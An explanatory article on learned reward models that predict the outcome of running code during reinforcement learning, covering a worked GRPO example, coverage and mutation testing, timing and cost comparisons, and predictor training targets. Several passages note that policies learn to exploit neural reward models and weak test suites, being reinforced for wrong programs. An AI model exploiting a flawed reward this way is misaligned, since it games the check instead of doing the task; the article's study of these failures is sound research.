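# Reward models that predict the result of running code: how much time they save and when their rankings can be trusted

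## What is replaced when a model predicts the result of running code?

A surrogate reward model is a trained model that reads a program and estimates what would happen if a computer ran it. Researchers build these models mainly for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes many attempts at a task, gets a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards the ones that scored well. When the task is to write code, the reward normally comes from execution feedback. The training system compiles the attempt, runs it, and records whether it passed its tests, how long it took, or how much memory it used. Training on rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A surrogate reward model replaces the run with an estimate of its result.

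How good the estimate has to be depends on how training uses it. This is easiest to see in a single training step on a problem small enough to check by hand.

### One training step

*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reprints an example problem from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises. The task is to write a function, `next_perfect_square`, that returns the first perfect square greater than its integer argument. The problem comes with four unit tests, each of which calls the function on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The inputs 6, 36, 0 and −5 should give 9, 49, 1 and 0.

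The model being trained, called the policy, receives the problem text and writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, say four. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment that prevents faulty or destructive programs from doing damage outside it, runs each attempt on all four inputs. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | Method | What happens in the sandbox | Reward | Advantage |
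|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns 0 for negative input; otherwise takes the whole part of the square root, adds 1 and squares | Passes all four tests | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Rounds the square root up and squares it | Returns 36 for input 36 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Counts up from 0 until the square exceeds the input | Passes all four tests | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Same as rollout 1, but with no case for negative input | Crashes on −5 | 0 | −1 |

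The last column comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gets 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out this dependence on convention, and adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

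Every token of a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. Training makes the tokens of rollouts 1 and 3 more likely and those of 2 and 4 less likely. All of rollout 4's tokens get the same −1, even though its program is only one missing case away from being correct. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also clips the update, which limits how much a batch of rollouts can change the policy, and penalises drift from a reference model. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

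Real training runs follow the same steps on a larger scale. To train Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a model for programming contests, the system sampled eight rollouts per problem and ran each program in its own container against hundreds of tests on average. The reward was 1 for passing them all and −1 for a wrong answer, for running longer than 15 seconds or for using more than 4 GB of memory. (Using −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives the same four numbers as before.) DeepSeek-R1's training sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step, so the system had to check 512 answers, some of them programs, before it could update the policy.

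A predictor used as the reward replaces only the sandbox in this loop. The policy still writes rollouts, and GRPO still turns rewards into advantages. If the predictor reads the four programs and returns 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the advantages become +1.30, −1.30, +0.56 and −0.56. The signs are right, but rollout 3 now gets less than half the credit of rollout 1 for an equally correct program.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a predictor that rated every program 0.3 too high would produce exactly the same advantages. Only the relative scores of attempts at the same prompt matter, which is why so much of the literature reports rank correlations with real runs. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. When all the rollouts for a problem pass, execution scores them all 1, every deviation from the mean is zero, and there is nothing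 to learn. Nous Research discards such groups, and found that its starting model already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems every time. A predictor will rarely return an exact tie. It might score four correct programs 0.91, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.90, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.45, −1.34, +1.34 and −0.45. Unless the training code guards against this, these meaningless differences affect the policy as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did in the example above.

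### Coverage and mutation kill rate

Sometimes the policy's job is to write the tests. Whether a test passes is then a poor guide to its worth, since a test that checks nothing will pass. Two other kinds of execution feedback fill the gap, and rollout 1, written out, is enough to show both:

```
def next_perfect_square(n):
    if n < 0:
        return 0
    root = int(n ** 0.5)
    return (root + 1) ** 2
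```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. The body has four such lines. If the only test input is 6, three of them run and `return 0` does not, so coverage is 75%. Adding the input −5 raises it to 100%.

Mutation testing is a stricter check than coverage because it measures whether the tests would notice a bug. A tool plants small bugs in the function, one at a time, and reruns the suite on each altered copy, or mutant. The mutation kill rate is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. For example, the tool could make four mutants by changing `root + 1` to `root - 1`, the final `** 2` to `* 2`, `return 0` to `return 1`, and `n < 0` to `n <= 0`. The suite with inputs 6 and −5 kills the first three but misses the last, which returns a wrong result only when the input is 0. The suite therefore has a kill rate of 75% despite its full coverage. Adding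 a third test with input 0 raises the kill rate to 100% and leaves coverage unchanged.

*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) adds one new test to an existing suite and measures how these two quantities change, using standard tools (coverage.py and mutpy for Python, JaCoCo and PIT for Java). It counts the test as useful if it runs correctly and raises either quantity. Its predictor takes the source file, the existing tests and the new test as input, and estimates those outcomes without compiling anything. Mutation testing is an obvious target for prediction because each mutant can require another run of the suite.

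### Reward, filter or selector

The same four scores (0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4) can serve quite different purposes, and an error does different damage in each.

When the scores are used as the training reward, all four enter the update, and the code may never run. The updated policy then writes different programs. If the predictor consistently overrates some kind of wrong program, the policy will tend to produce more of that kind, so an error that was rare at the start of training may become more common.

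A filter uses the model's prediction to decide which rollouts to run in the sandbox. With a cut-off of 0.5, rollouts 1 and 3 are run and the other two are not. Overrating a wrong program then wastes one run, because the real run still decides the result. Underrating a correct program is worse, because it is never run and nobody finds out that it was correct. Bruches and colleagues propose using their predictor to filter larger pools of candidate tests. They also suggest using it as a reward, but did not try it in reinforcement learning.

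In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N candidate programs for one problem, and the system then returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns rollout 1, and it would do so however the predictor ordered the other three. The policy does not adapt to the scores. A good selection result is therefore evidence that the predictor can put a good program at the top of a fixed set, but it does not show what would happen if the policy were trained against the same predictor for several hundred steps.

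### Earlier predictors

Programmers were already replacing programs with learned imitations for reasons unrelated to rewards. In *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021) trained a neural network to copy llvm-mca, a simulator of about 10,000 lines that predicts how many clock cycles a processor needs for a short sequence of instructions. The network handled 2,820 sequences per second against the simulator's 1,742, a speed-up of 1.6 times, and its answers differed from the simulator's by 9.1% on average. Measured against a physical processor, the simulator was off by 25.0% and the network, which reproduced the simulator's errors and added a few of its own, was off by 27.1%. In another experiment, Renda and colleagues searched for better simulator settings by optimising against a network, then put those settings back into the real simulator, where they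 reduced its error by 5%. Training a policy on predicted rewards is similar, but it is easy to leave out the final check against the original program.

In code generation, predicted results were first used alongside running the code. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, ran every sampled program and gave it −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same four values. CodeRL also trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. Its predictions determined how much weight each token received in the update, so the reward did not have to apply equally to the whole program. But the sign and size of the reward still came from the tests, and the weighting also required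 running the program because it used the critic's probability for the outcome that had actually occurred. After training, the critic could be used without a known outcome. If every candidate program failed the example tests, the critic's predictions were used to select the most promising ones for repair.

Neural rankers choose among programs without running them. Inala and colleagues gave practical reasons for this approach: users may have no tests, unfinished projects often cannot run, and generated code can delete files. They sampled 100 programs per training task, ran each once to obtain a label, and trained CodeRanker to predict the label from the text alone. Labels that included details such as the type of error or the line where it occurred produced better rankings than labels that only marked programs right or wrong. Taking the top-ranked program instead of a random one raised the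 success rate of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, from 26% to 39.6% on validation problems, but only from 3.8% to 4.5% on the test set. The validation result somewhat overstates the benefit because that set contained only problems that Codex had solved at least once in its 100 tries.

Predictors trained to fully replace the execution reward in code came later and met some resistance. GRPO was first used with a learned reward model, for mathematics. A year later, the DeepSeek-R1 team refused to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including coding, arguing that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), still recommends execution as the main reward wherever tests exist. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training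 with two existing reward models, one built for code, produced worse policies than training with execution. They then built their own predictor, which produced better policies than execution on average.

### Passing is not the same as correct

That last result makes more sense given that a real run shows only what a program does on the inputs someone thought to include, so it is an incomplete standard for judging a prediction. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists "misleading" among the faults of execution rewards, along with slow and sparse.

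If the −5 test is removed from the worked example, rollout 4 passes, the rewards become 1, 0, 1, 1, and the advantages become +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. Training then reinforces rollout 4, which crashes on negative numbers, as strongly as the two correct programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so the error will not average out over many steps. An audit by Rajan, which that paper cites, found that between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public code-training benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution.

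Tests for real software have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, by covering code the original tests never reached and adding tests to catch plausible but wrong fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five. This figure calls for some caution because stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that 53 of 500 tasks had a new test that depended on details of the reference fix, and revised or removed those tests.

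*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives an example of each kind of error. In a task from pandas, a Python library for data tables, a patch passed every original test while ignoring one of the function's options. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, a test relied on a private method not mentioned in the bug report, so a correct fix could fail. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who assembled the training set for a model called DeepCoder, kept only problems whose official solution passes all the tests. This filter removes test suites that reject the official solution but keeps those that accept wrong solutions as well, so it would have kept the example without its −5 test.

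A predictor learns from labels that such suites produce. If the suite lacks the −5 test, rollout 4 is labeled correct in the training data, and the predictor learns to give similar programs high scores. The missing test also distorts evaluation. A predictor that gave rollout 4 a score of 0.4 would be right about the program, but a comparison with the sandbox would count the score as a mistake.

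## How much time does prediction save?

Judging by most published timings, using a predictor usually doesn't make training much faster, which makes its mistakes harder to accept. When language models train on programming tasks, running the code typically takes less than a quarter of the time in each step, so even an instant predictor could save no more than that. Prediction saves more when one reward requires many runs, as in mutation testing, or when someone would otherwise have to write the tests or build an environment to run them in.

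### The cost of one reward

For one program with M tests, execution includes preparing a sandbox with the right libraries and, in some languages, compiling the code:

execution time = set-up + compilation + M × time per test

A predictor replaces running the program with a single forward pass, in which the network reads the problem and the program and outputs a score. This is much faster than writing the program, because a language model normally needs a separate pass for every token it writes.

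Sandboxes can run a batch of rollouts in parallel, but in synchronous training the policy cannot update until the last result is in. If 63 programs finish in two seconds and the 64th loops forever, the whole batch waits until the time limit. In *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a code writer and a test writer against each other, that limit is 10 seconds. Sandboxes also fail for reasons unrelated to the program. After such a failure, the *Code-A1* system waits 60 seconds before retrying, and makes up to five attempts.

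Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *RollPacker*, a system for faster reinforcement learning, and found that about 5% of prompts reached their 30-second limit. At that rate, a batch of 128 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one such prompt, so nearly every step waits for a timeout. A predictor avoids this wait because its running time depends on the length of the program, so it processes an infinite loop as quickly as a correct solution of the same length.

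### From one reward to the whole step

The reward is only one part of a training step:

step time = generation + reward + update

If a predictor delivers rewards k times faster, only the middle term shrinks:

new step time = generation + reward / k + update

Suppose a training step spends 60 seconds on generation, 30 on computing the reward and 10 on the update. A predictor that is 3.5 times faster than execution cuts the reward time to 8.6 seconds and the whole step from 100 seconds to 78.6, so training runs 1.27 times faster. Even an instant predictor would leave 70 seconds, so speeding up the reward can make training at most 1.43 times faster.

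Even this estimate holds only if execution starts after all the programs have been written. Many systems send each program to a sandbox as soon as it is finished, while the policy is still writing the others. Most of the 30 seconds then overlaps with generation and adds nothing to the total time. The table covers this case, assuming that five seconds remain and that the predictor would shorten them by the same factor.

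| Arrangement | Generation | Reward time not hidden | Update | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution after generation | 60 s | 30 s | 10 s | 100 s |
| Predictor after generation | 60 s | 8.6 s | 10 s | 78.6 s |
| Execution during generation | 60 s | 5 s | 10 s | 75 s |
| Predictor during generation | 60 s | 1.4 s | 10 s | 71.4 s |

In this example, starting execution earlier saves more time than switching to the predictor. Once execution overlaps with generation, the predictor speeds up the step by a factor of only 1.05.

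### CodeScaler's tenfold speed-up

Zhu and colleagues advertise a tenfold reduction in latency for their predictor, CodeScaler. They measured it in best-of-N selection, not in training. A 7B model (one with seven billion parameters) wrote eight candidate programs for each of 467 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The method they compared against, CURE, has the same model write eight tests per problem, runs every candidate on every test, and picks the candidate that passes the most. CodeScaler scores each candidate once. With N candidates and M tests, the times per problem are:

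CURE = N × time to write a program + M × time to write a test + N × M × time to run a test

CodeScaler = N × time to write a program + N × time to score a program

Zhu and colleagues left out the first term, which is the same for both, and measured the rest on a machine with one A100 GPU.

| | CURE | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979.3 s | none |
| Running tests | 516.7 s | none |
| Scoring programs | none | 146.1 s |
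| Total per problem | 3.20 s | 0.31 s |

CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing tests. It is fair to count that time when a user has a problem without tests, but reinforcement learning on execution feedback normally uses existing tests. CodeScaler was about 3.5 times as fast as execution alone (516.7 / 146.1).

This factor depends on the number of tests per problem. CURE made 29,888 test runs (467 × 8 × 8), averaging 17 milliseconds each. CodeScaler scored 3,736 programs at 39 milliseconds each, so scoring a program took about as long as running 2.3 tests. With two tests per problem, execution would have been slightly faster. With the hundreds of tests per problem that Nous Research used, the predictor's advantage on the same machine could be far larger. But execution can also be made faster, because tests are easy to spread over more processor cores, and a system that gives credit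 only for passing every test can stop at the first failure.

### Mutation testing: hours against days

Bruches and colleagues report a larger saving for RM-RF, which predicts whether a new unit test is useful. Their 22B model made predictions for all their samples in less than three hours, while building the projects and running everything took "several days". If that means three days, prediction was 24 times faster.

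A large speedup is plausible here. If a test suite takes five seconds and the mutation tool plants 200 bugs, computing a single reward can take up to 1,000 seconds of test runs, while the predictor needs to read the code only once. Bruches and colleagues also excluded tests that ran for more than 30 seconds, which removed some of the slowest jobs from the comparison.

The exact speedup means little, though, because they do not say what hardware did the building and running. Mutation tests can run independently, so ten machines might finish three days of work in about seven hours. They also timed a 22B model but got their best accuracy from a 7B version, which would normally be faster, so the timing probably understates the saving.

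Execution is also the slowest part of training a compiler optimiser. In *Pearl* (2025), the policy chooses transformations that should make a program faster, and the reward is the measured run time. Checking that the transformations are legal takes about 30% of training time, and compiling and running the programs takes most of the rest. One training run takes weeks. Predicting run time could save a lot of time, because choosing a transformation is quick compared with measuring its effect.

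### How much of training goes on execution

In ordinary code generation, by contrast, writing a long answer takes much more time than checking it. Gao and colleagues timed a 14B policy on programming problems, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and 1,024 programs per step. Generation took 66% of the time, the reward 13% and the update 21%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for generation in a code model with the same length limit, which leaves at most 16% for the reward and the update together. Answers can also get longer during training, which makes the reward a smaller part of each step. In one *History Rhymes* run, the average length grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

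Policies that repair real software take longer still, because they search through files, edit them and run commands before submitting a fix. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,308 seconds per rollout. Scoring the result took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three rewards was used. The paper's own predictor was the slowest, taking longer than running the tests, because it searches the repository several times before scoring a fix and so needs far more than one forward pass.

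In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's service for running sandboxes during training. They traced 3,734 training steps on repository tasks to find out what delayed each model update. Running the tests took 8–11% of step time with one test suite per fix, and 38% with two. Getting a fresh sandbox for the tests took another 4.5–6.8%.

The last column of the table shows how much faster training would be if running code took no time and nothing else changed.

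| Training run | Time spent running code | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, 14B policy (Gao and colleagues) | 13% | 1.15× |
| The same after shortening generation (Gao and colleagues) | nearly 22% | 1.28× |
| Code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens (*History Rhymes*) | at most 16% | 1.19× |
| Repository tasks, 9B policy (Zeng and colleagues) | under 7.2% | 1.08× |
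| Repository tasks, one test suite (Yan and colleagues) | 8–11% | 1.09–1.12× |
| Repository tasks, two test suites (Yan and colleagues) | 38% | 1.61× |

These limits are approximate. Yan and colleagues warn that the shares they report do not translate directly into faster training, because a sandbox that finishes early also frees a place for the next rollout. Execution matters more once engineers have dealt with slow generation, as the second row shows. Gao and colleagues postponed prompts with very long answers and processed them together, which made training 1.48 times faster and raised the reward's share of the remaining time from 13% to nearly 22%.

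### A cheap reward that needs no learning

Ouyang and colleagues found that execution took much more time. They trained four code models of 7–8B parameters with five different rewards, using one H200 GPU and up to 719 steps per run. For the two autoregressive models, which write from left to right like most language models, training on execution took 2.06 and 1.93 times as long as training on rewards that only check the format or syntax. If those simple checks take almost no time, execution made up about half of the training time.

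Answer length probably explains the difference from the runs in the table. Ouyang and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so generation took little time and execution made up a larger share of the total. The sandbox may not explain the whole difference, since the autoregressive models also wrote longer answers under some rewards than under others. A reward for similarity to a reference solution was among the fastest because it encouraged short programs.

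The other two models were diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over a fixed number of rounds. They generated text so slowly that running code in the sandbox made little difference. Training with the other rewards took 0.94 to 1.09 times as long as with the simplest ones, and running the code reduced throughput only modestly.

One of the faster rewards was static checking, which inspects code without running it. A program called Pylint looks for problems such as undefined names and unreachable lines, and scores the code from 0 to 10. Training with this reward took about as long as training with the simplest checks. For the autoregressive models, that was up to 50% less time than training with execution. Pylint requires no GPU, training data or labels.

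For three of the four models, policies trained with static checking beat those trained with execution on at least three of five benchmark scores. For the diffusion model Dream-Coder, static checking raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 70.1% to 73.8%, while execution lowered it to 68.3%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, execution raised the HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, while static checking lowered it to 85.4%.

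Some of these differences are tiny. Seed-Coder's advantage from static checking on HumanEval was a single problem, and all the runs used the same random seed. Pylint also doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. It could not detect that rollout 4 in the earlier example crashes on −5, and it would give a high score to a tidy solution to the wrong problem. Still, a learned predictor meant to save time should at least beat Pylint, and comparing it only with execution doesn't show whether it does.

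### Making execution faster

Engineers can also reduce the waiting while still using real results. The simplest method is to start computing each reward as soon as its program is ready, as in the worked example. When Gao and colleagues did this in runs that mixed code with mathematics and general questions, training became 1.48 times faster for a 7B policy, 1.35 times for a 14B one and 1.18 times for a 32B one. The larger policies were allowed longer answers, so computing rewards took up a smaller share of each training step.

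They also shortened the time limit. For each test, their system records the longest time that any correct program has taken so far, and stops new programs at 1.5 times that value:

time limit = min(max(2 s, 1.5 × slowest correct run), 30 s)

If the slowest correct program took four seconds, an infinite loop now stops after six seconds instead of 30. In a test with a 7B policy on code, generation and reward computation together became 1.6 times faster on average. However, a correct but unusually slow program could get a reward of zero.

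Caching reduces set-up time. Repository tasks use container images, which are packaged copies of a project with everything it needs to run. Yan and colleagues found that a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds to create when the machine had to download the image, and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) unpacks cached copies of the repository and its installed packages into an ordinary sandbox instead of using containers. Unpacking takes nearly half of the remaining preparation time.

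A system can also start sandboxes in advance and keep them ready in a pool. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the typical wait for a test sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But the average training step became only 8.7 seconds shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer, so there may have been no real gain. The idle sandboxes also raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times its previous level. A predictor that removes the same short wait could easily have as little effect on step time.

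For repository tasks, much of the sandbox time is part of the rollout, and predicting the final reward does not remove it. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this part as:

sandbox time per rollout = creation + getting ready + sum of the times for each action + coordination

In tests by five authors who all work at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, a rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest type of sandbox and 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the model's thinking time and the time to compute the reward. Over a million rollouts, the difference adds up to about 5,300 hours of machine time. The policy needs these actions to explore the code, whether the reward comes from running code or from a prediction.

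Asynchronous training offers a bigger gain. It updates the policy with whatever rollouts are ready while others continue. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, completed seven steps in 7.5 hours this way, compared with three steps using synchronous training. After a correction for differences in computing speed, each step took 1.0 hour instead of 1.9. But some rollouts come from an older version of the policy, which Gao and colleagues say often reduces accuracy.

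### Building the environment

Someone has to set up a working environment for a project before its code can be run. *DOCKSMITH* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dominant bottleneck for training on real software. The researchers trained a model specifically to build containers, and it produced an environment that correctly distinguished the broken code from the fixed code in 39.72% of benchmark tasks, the best result among the models they compared. The rate was 51% for Python projects and 19% for Java.

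The stronger practical argument for Dockerless is that no one has to build an environment for each project. The policy works in one basic Linux image, and Dockerless judges the fix by reading the repository. This adds a little time to every rollout, but it allows training on projects that execution-based training would have to leave out. CodeScaler has a similar advantage for contest problems, since Zhu and colleagues could add 20,000 newly generated ones to its training set without writing tests for them.

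### What the predictor costs

Tests run on ordinary processors, while a predictor needs GPU memory. The largest CodeScaler, with 8B parameters, needs about 16 GB for its weights alone at the usual 16-bit precision. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions with 1.7B and 4B parameters, which need less memory but produced weaker policies.

Besides taking up memory, a judge model often has GPUs reserved for it during training, sometimes a quarter of the total, according to Gao and colleagues. They found that a GPU reserved for a 7B judge used only 22.6% of its computing capacity on average. They moved the judge onto the policy's GPUs and kept at least half of the judge's weights in ordinary memory so that both models would fit.

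Yan and colleagues estimated that their sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as their GPUs. Most of their runs used 16 GPUs, so adding one for a predictor would raise the GPU bill by 6.25%, which is more than all the sandboxes cost. Prediction can therefore save time but cost more money, unless the predictor runs when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

The training labels also come from execution. To train CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues ran 250 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning with real tests, sampling eight programs per problem. They built 52,574 pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the samples generated after step 100. Bruches and colleagues ran their coverage and mutation tools on more than 22,000 samples. Even Dockerless was trained on 3,700 issues with test results, which required working environments for those projects.

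In the worked example, a 250-step run to collect labels would take 25,000 seconds. The predictor saves 21.4 seconds per step, so it would take about 1,170 steps to recover that time, not counting the time spent training the predictor. If execution already overlaps with generation, the saving drops to 3.6 seconds per step and breaking even takes about 5,250 steps, or 21 more runs of the same length. A team that has kept the programs and test results from earlier training runs would break even sooner, because it already has the labels.

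## What can a predictor be trained to output?

Running a program shows which tests passed, what the program printed, any error that stopped it, and how long it took. Researchers can train a predictor to output any of these, and their choice determines what its score can mean. In the worked example, rollout 4 returns the right square for 6, 36 and 0 but crashes on −5. The table shows what four kinds of predictor would learn from that run.

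| Form | Target for rollout 4 | Loss | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability | The token NO | Cross-entropy on that token | Estimated chance of passing |
| Score learned from pairs | Any number below rollout 1's | Bradley–Terry | Order among attempts at one problem |
| Written number | 0.75, the share of tests passed | Cross-entropy on each digit | A quantity on a fixed scale |
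| Simulated result | "3 passed, 1 failed", with the error message | Cross-entropy on every token | Nothing until a rule turns the text into a reward |

### A pass probability

The prompt contains the task and the program and asks whether the program passes. The model should answer YES or NO. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a raw number, or logit, for every token it could write. The logits of these two tokens give a probability:

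p = exp(logit of YES) / (exp(logit of YES) + exp(logit of NO))

If the logits for rollout 4 are 0.5 for YES and 2.0 for NO, p is 0.18. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Rollout 4 fails, so the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If it had passed, the loss would have been −ln 0.18, or 1.70. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when p matches the actual pass rate of similar programs, which is why p can be used as a probability.

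However, the predictor's score is a probability of passing for the mix of programs in the training data. Suppose half of those programs passed, but only 20% of the policy's programs do. A score of 0.8 then corresponds to a real chance of about 0.5. Adjusting scores for the lower pass rate never reverses the order of two scores, so the rankings stay the same. But a filter that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the uncorrected scores would send far too many bad programs to the sandbox.

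Dockerless, the judge that Zeng and colleagues built for repository tasks, gives its verdict as the token 1 or 0 instead of YES or NO. Its input includes the bug report, the candidate patch and the reference patch (a known correct fix). The model first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it could break, then searches the repository for answers before deciding. Zeng and colleagues generated the training examples with a stronger model, GLM-5, and kept only those in which its verdict matched the real test results. This removes the cases that were hardest for GLM-5, which could make the trained model's probabilities too confident.

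On patches for SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0%, meaning that a correct patch outscored an incorrect one 81% of the time. Without questions or searching, its AUC was still 78.3%, so most of its ability to rank patches comes from comparing the texts in its prompt, including the reference patch.

A predictor can also give several such answers at once, as RM-RF does for coverage and mutation kill rate.

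### A score learned from pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the information that one program is better than another. The network outputs a single number, s, for each program, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability of their order:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s of A − s of B)))

loss = −ln P(the better program is better)

Suppose an untrained predictor gives rollout 1, which is correct, a score of 1.2 and rollout 4 a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.38 and the loss would be 0.97.

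Training pushes the two scores apart by an amount that depends on the remaining doubt, 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If a step could change the scores directly, with a step size of 1, it would raise rollout 1 to 1.58 and lower rollout 4 to 0.32. The difference is now 1.26, P is 0.78 and the loss has fallen to 0.25. The next push would be smaller, because only 0.22 of doubt remains. (In reality the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other programs move too.)

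The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning. When every pair consists of two attempts at the same problem, training also doesn't tie the scores for one problem to those for another, so 1.2 might belong to a correct program on one problem and a wrong program on another. The score can't be read as a probability of passing either. Putting 1.2 into the formula by itself gives 0.77, but subtracting 3 from every score, which leaves the loss unchanged, would give 0.14 for the same program.

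A pairwise predictor's scores have no fixed cut-off that separates programs that pass from programs that fail. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares only attempts at the same problem, but a filter does. If all four rollouts for a problem are wrong, a pairwise predictor still ranks them, whereas a well-calibrated pass probability would be low for all four.

The worked example has two correct and two incorrect programs, so it yields four pairs. Eight attempts yield at most 16. A problem that the policy always or never solves yields no pairs, so CodeScaler's training pairs could come only from problems with mixed results. A YES/NO predictor could learn from every attempt, including those at problems that yield no pairs.

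### A number written digit by digit

A language model can predict run time or memory use by writing the number as text, as Regression Language Models do. The loss is again cross-entropy, summed over the digits. If a program takes 199 milliseconds and the model gives the three correct digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.223 = 1.139.

This loss doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. It is 1.14 whether the model puts the other half of its probability for the first digit on a 2, which suggests a time just over 200, or on a 9, which suggests one over 900. The model therefore has to learn from the data that 199 is close to 200. But it can express uncertainty. Sampling the answer several times gives a spread of numbers, and the median is a reasonable estimate.

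A predicted running time has a unit and a true zero, and can be compared between problems. It is a poor reward by itself because a program that crashes immediately also has a short running time, so the training system needs a separate check that the program works.

### Labels from past runs

All of these forms can draw on one archive of past runs, with the stored results converted into whichever target the predictor needs.

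A predictor's performance depends partly on which models wrote the programs in the archive. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early predictor that ranked attempts at repairing software. When the predictor was trained only on runs by Claude and GPT models, the success rate of the attempts it selected levelled off at around 22%. Training only on the policy's own runs brought moderate gains, and training on a mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

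A test result applies to the whole program, but training can use finer labels. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each line. A teacher model rewrote a line of a correct solution, changing either what it did or only how it was written. Ye and colleagues labeled the line positive if the altered program still passed its tests. This gave 6,143 training labels without human annotation. Some faulty lines passed because the original tests were too weak, so they had to add more tests. Each label comes from a small change to one known solution, so the labels are little help in judging a line that belongs to a different method.

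For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained another reward model on a teacher's rankings of several programs by quality, without running the programs. The resulting score approximates the teacher's judgment of quality, and it predicts execution feedback only as far as that judgment agrees with the feedback.

### Simulating the run

A predictor can instead write out what the program would print. Ordinary code then compares this text with the expected output and sets the reward. Mistakes are easy to inspect, but someone still has to write tests with known answers, so this method only saves running the program in a sandbox.

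A predictor that simulates a program's output can get that output wrong and still assign the right reward. This happens when the program is incorrect, because any simulated output other than the expected one leads to the right verdict. For a correct program, the simulation must match the expected output exactly.

*SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) tested 21 models on 1,160 programs, including contest solutions, scientific computing, buggy code and formal proofs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 59.47 out of 100, when it reasoned step by step, and averaged 51.59 when it answered immediately. These averages combine exact matches with partial credit for similar error messages, and the models are now old.

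Their finding about slow programs matters more for rewards, because those are the programs for which a prediction would save the most time. When a program needed more than one second to run, even the best models got almost none of the outputs right. On formal proofs, half of which were correct, some small models beat much larger ones only because they tended to label every proof correct. A predictor can therefore look good on a test set like this without having learned to find errors.

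Training helps a great deal. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded real runs line by line and had a language model explain them in plain English, including the value of each variable along the way. They discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. They trained their models on tens of millions of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train them to predict the output of contest programs, with a reward of +1 for an exact match and −1 otherwise.

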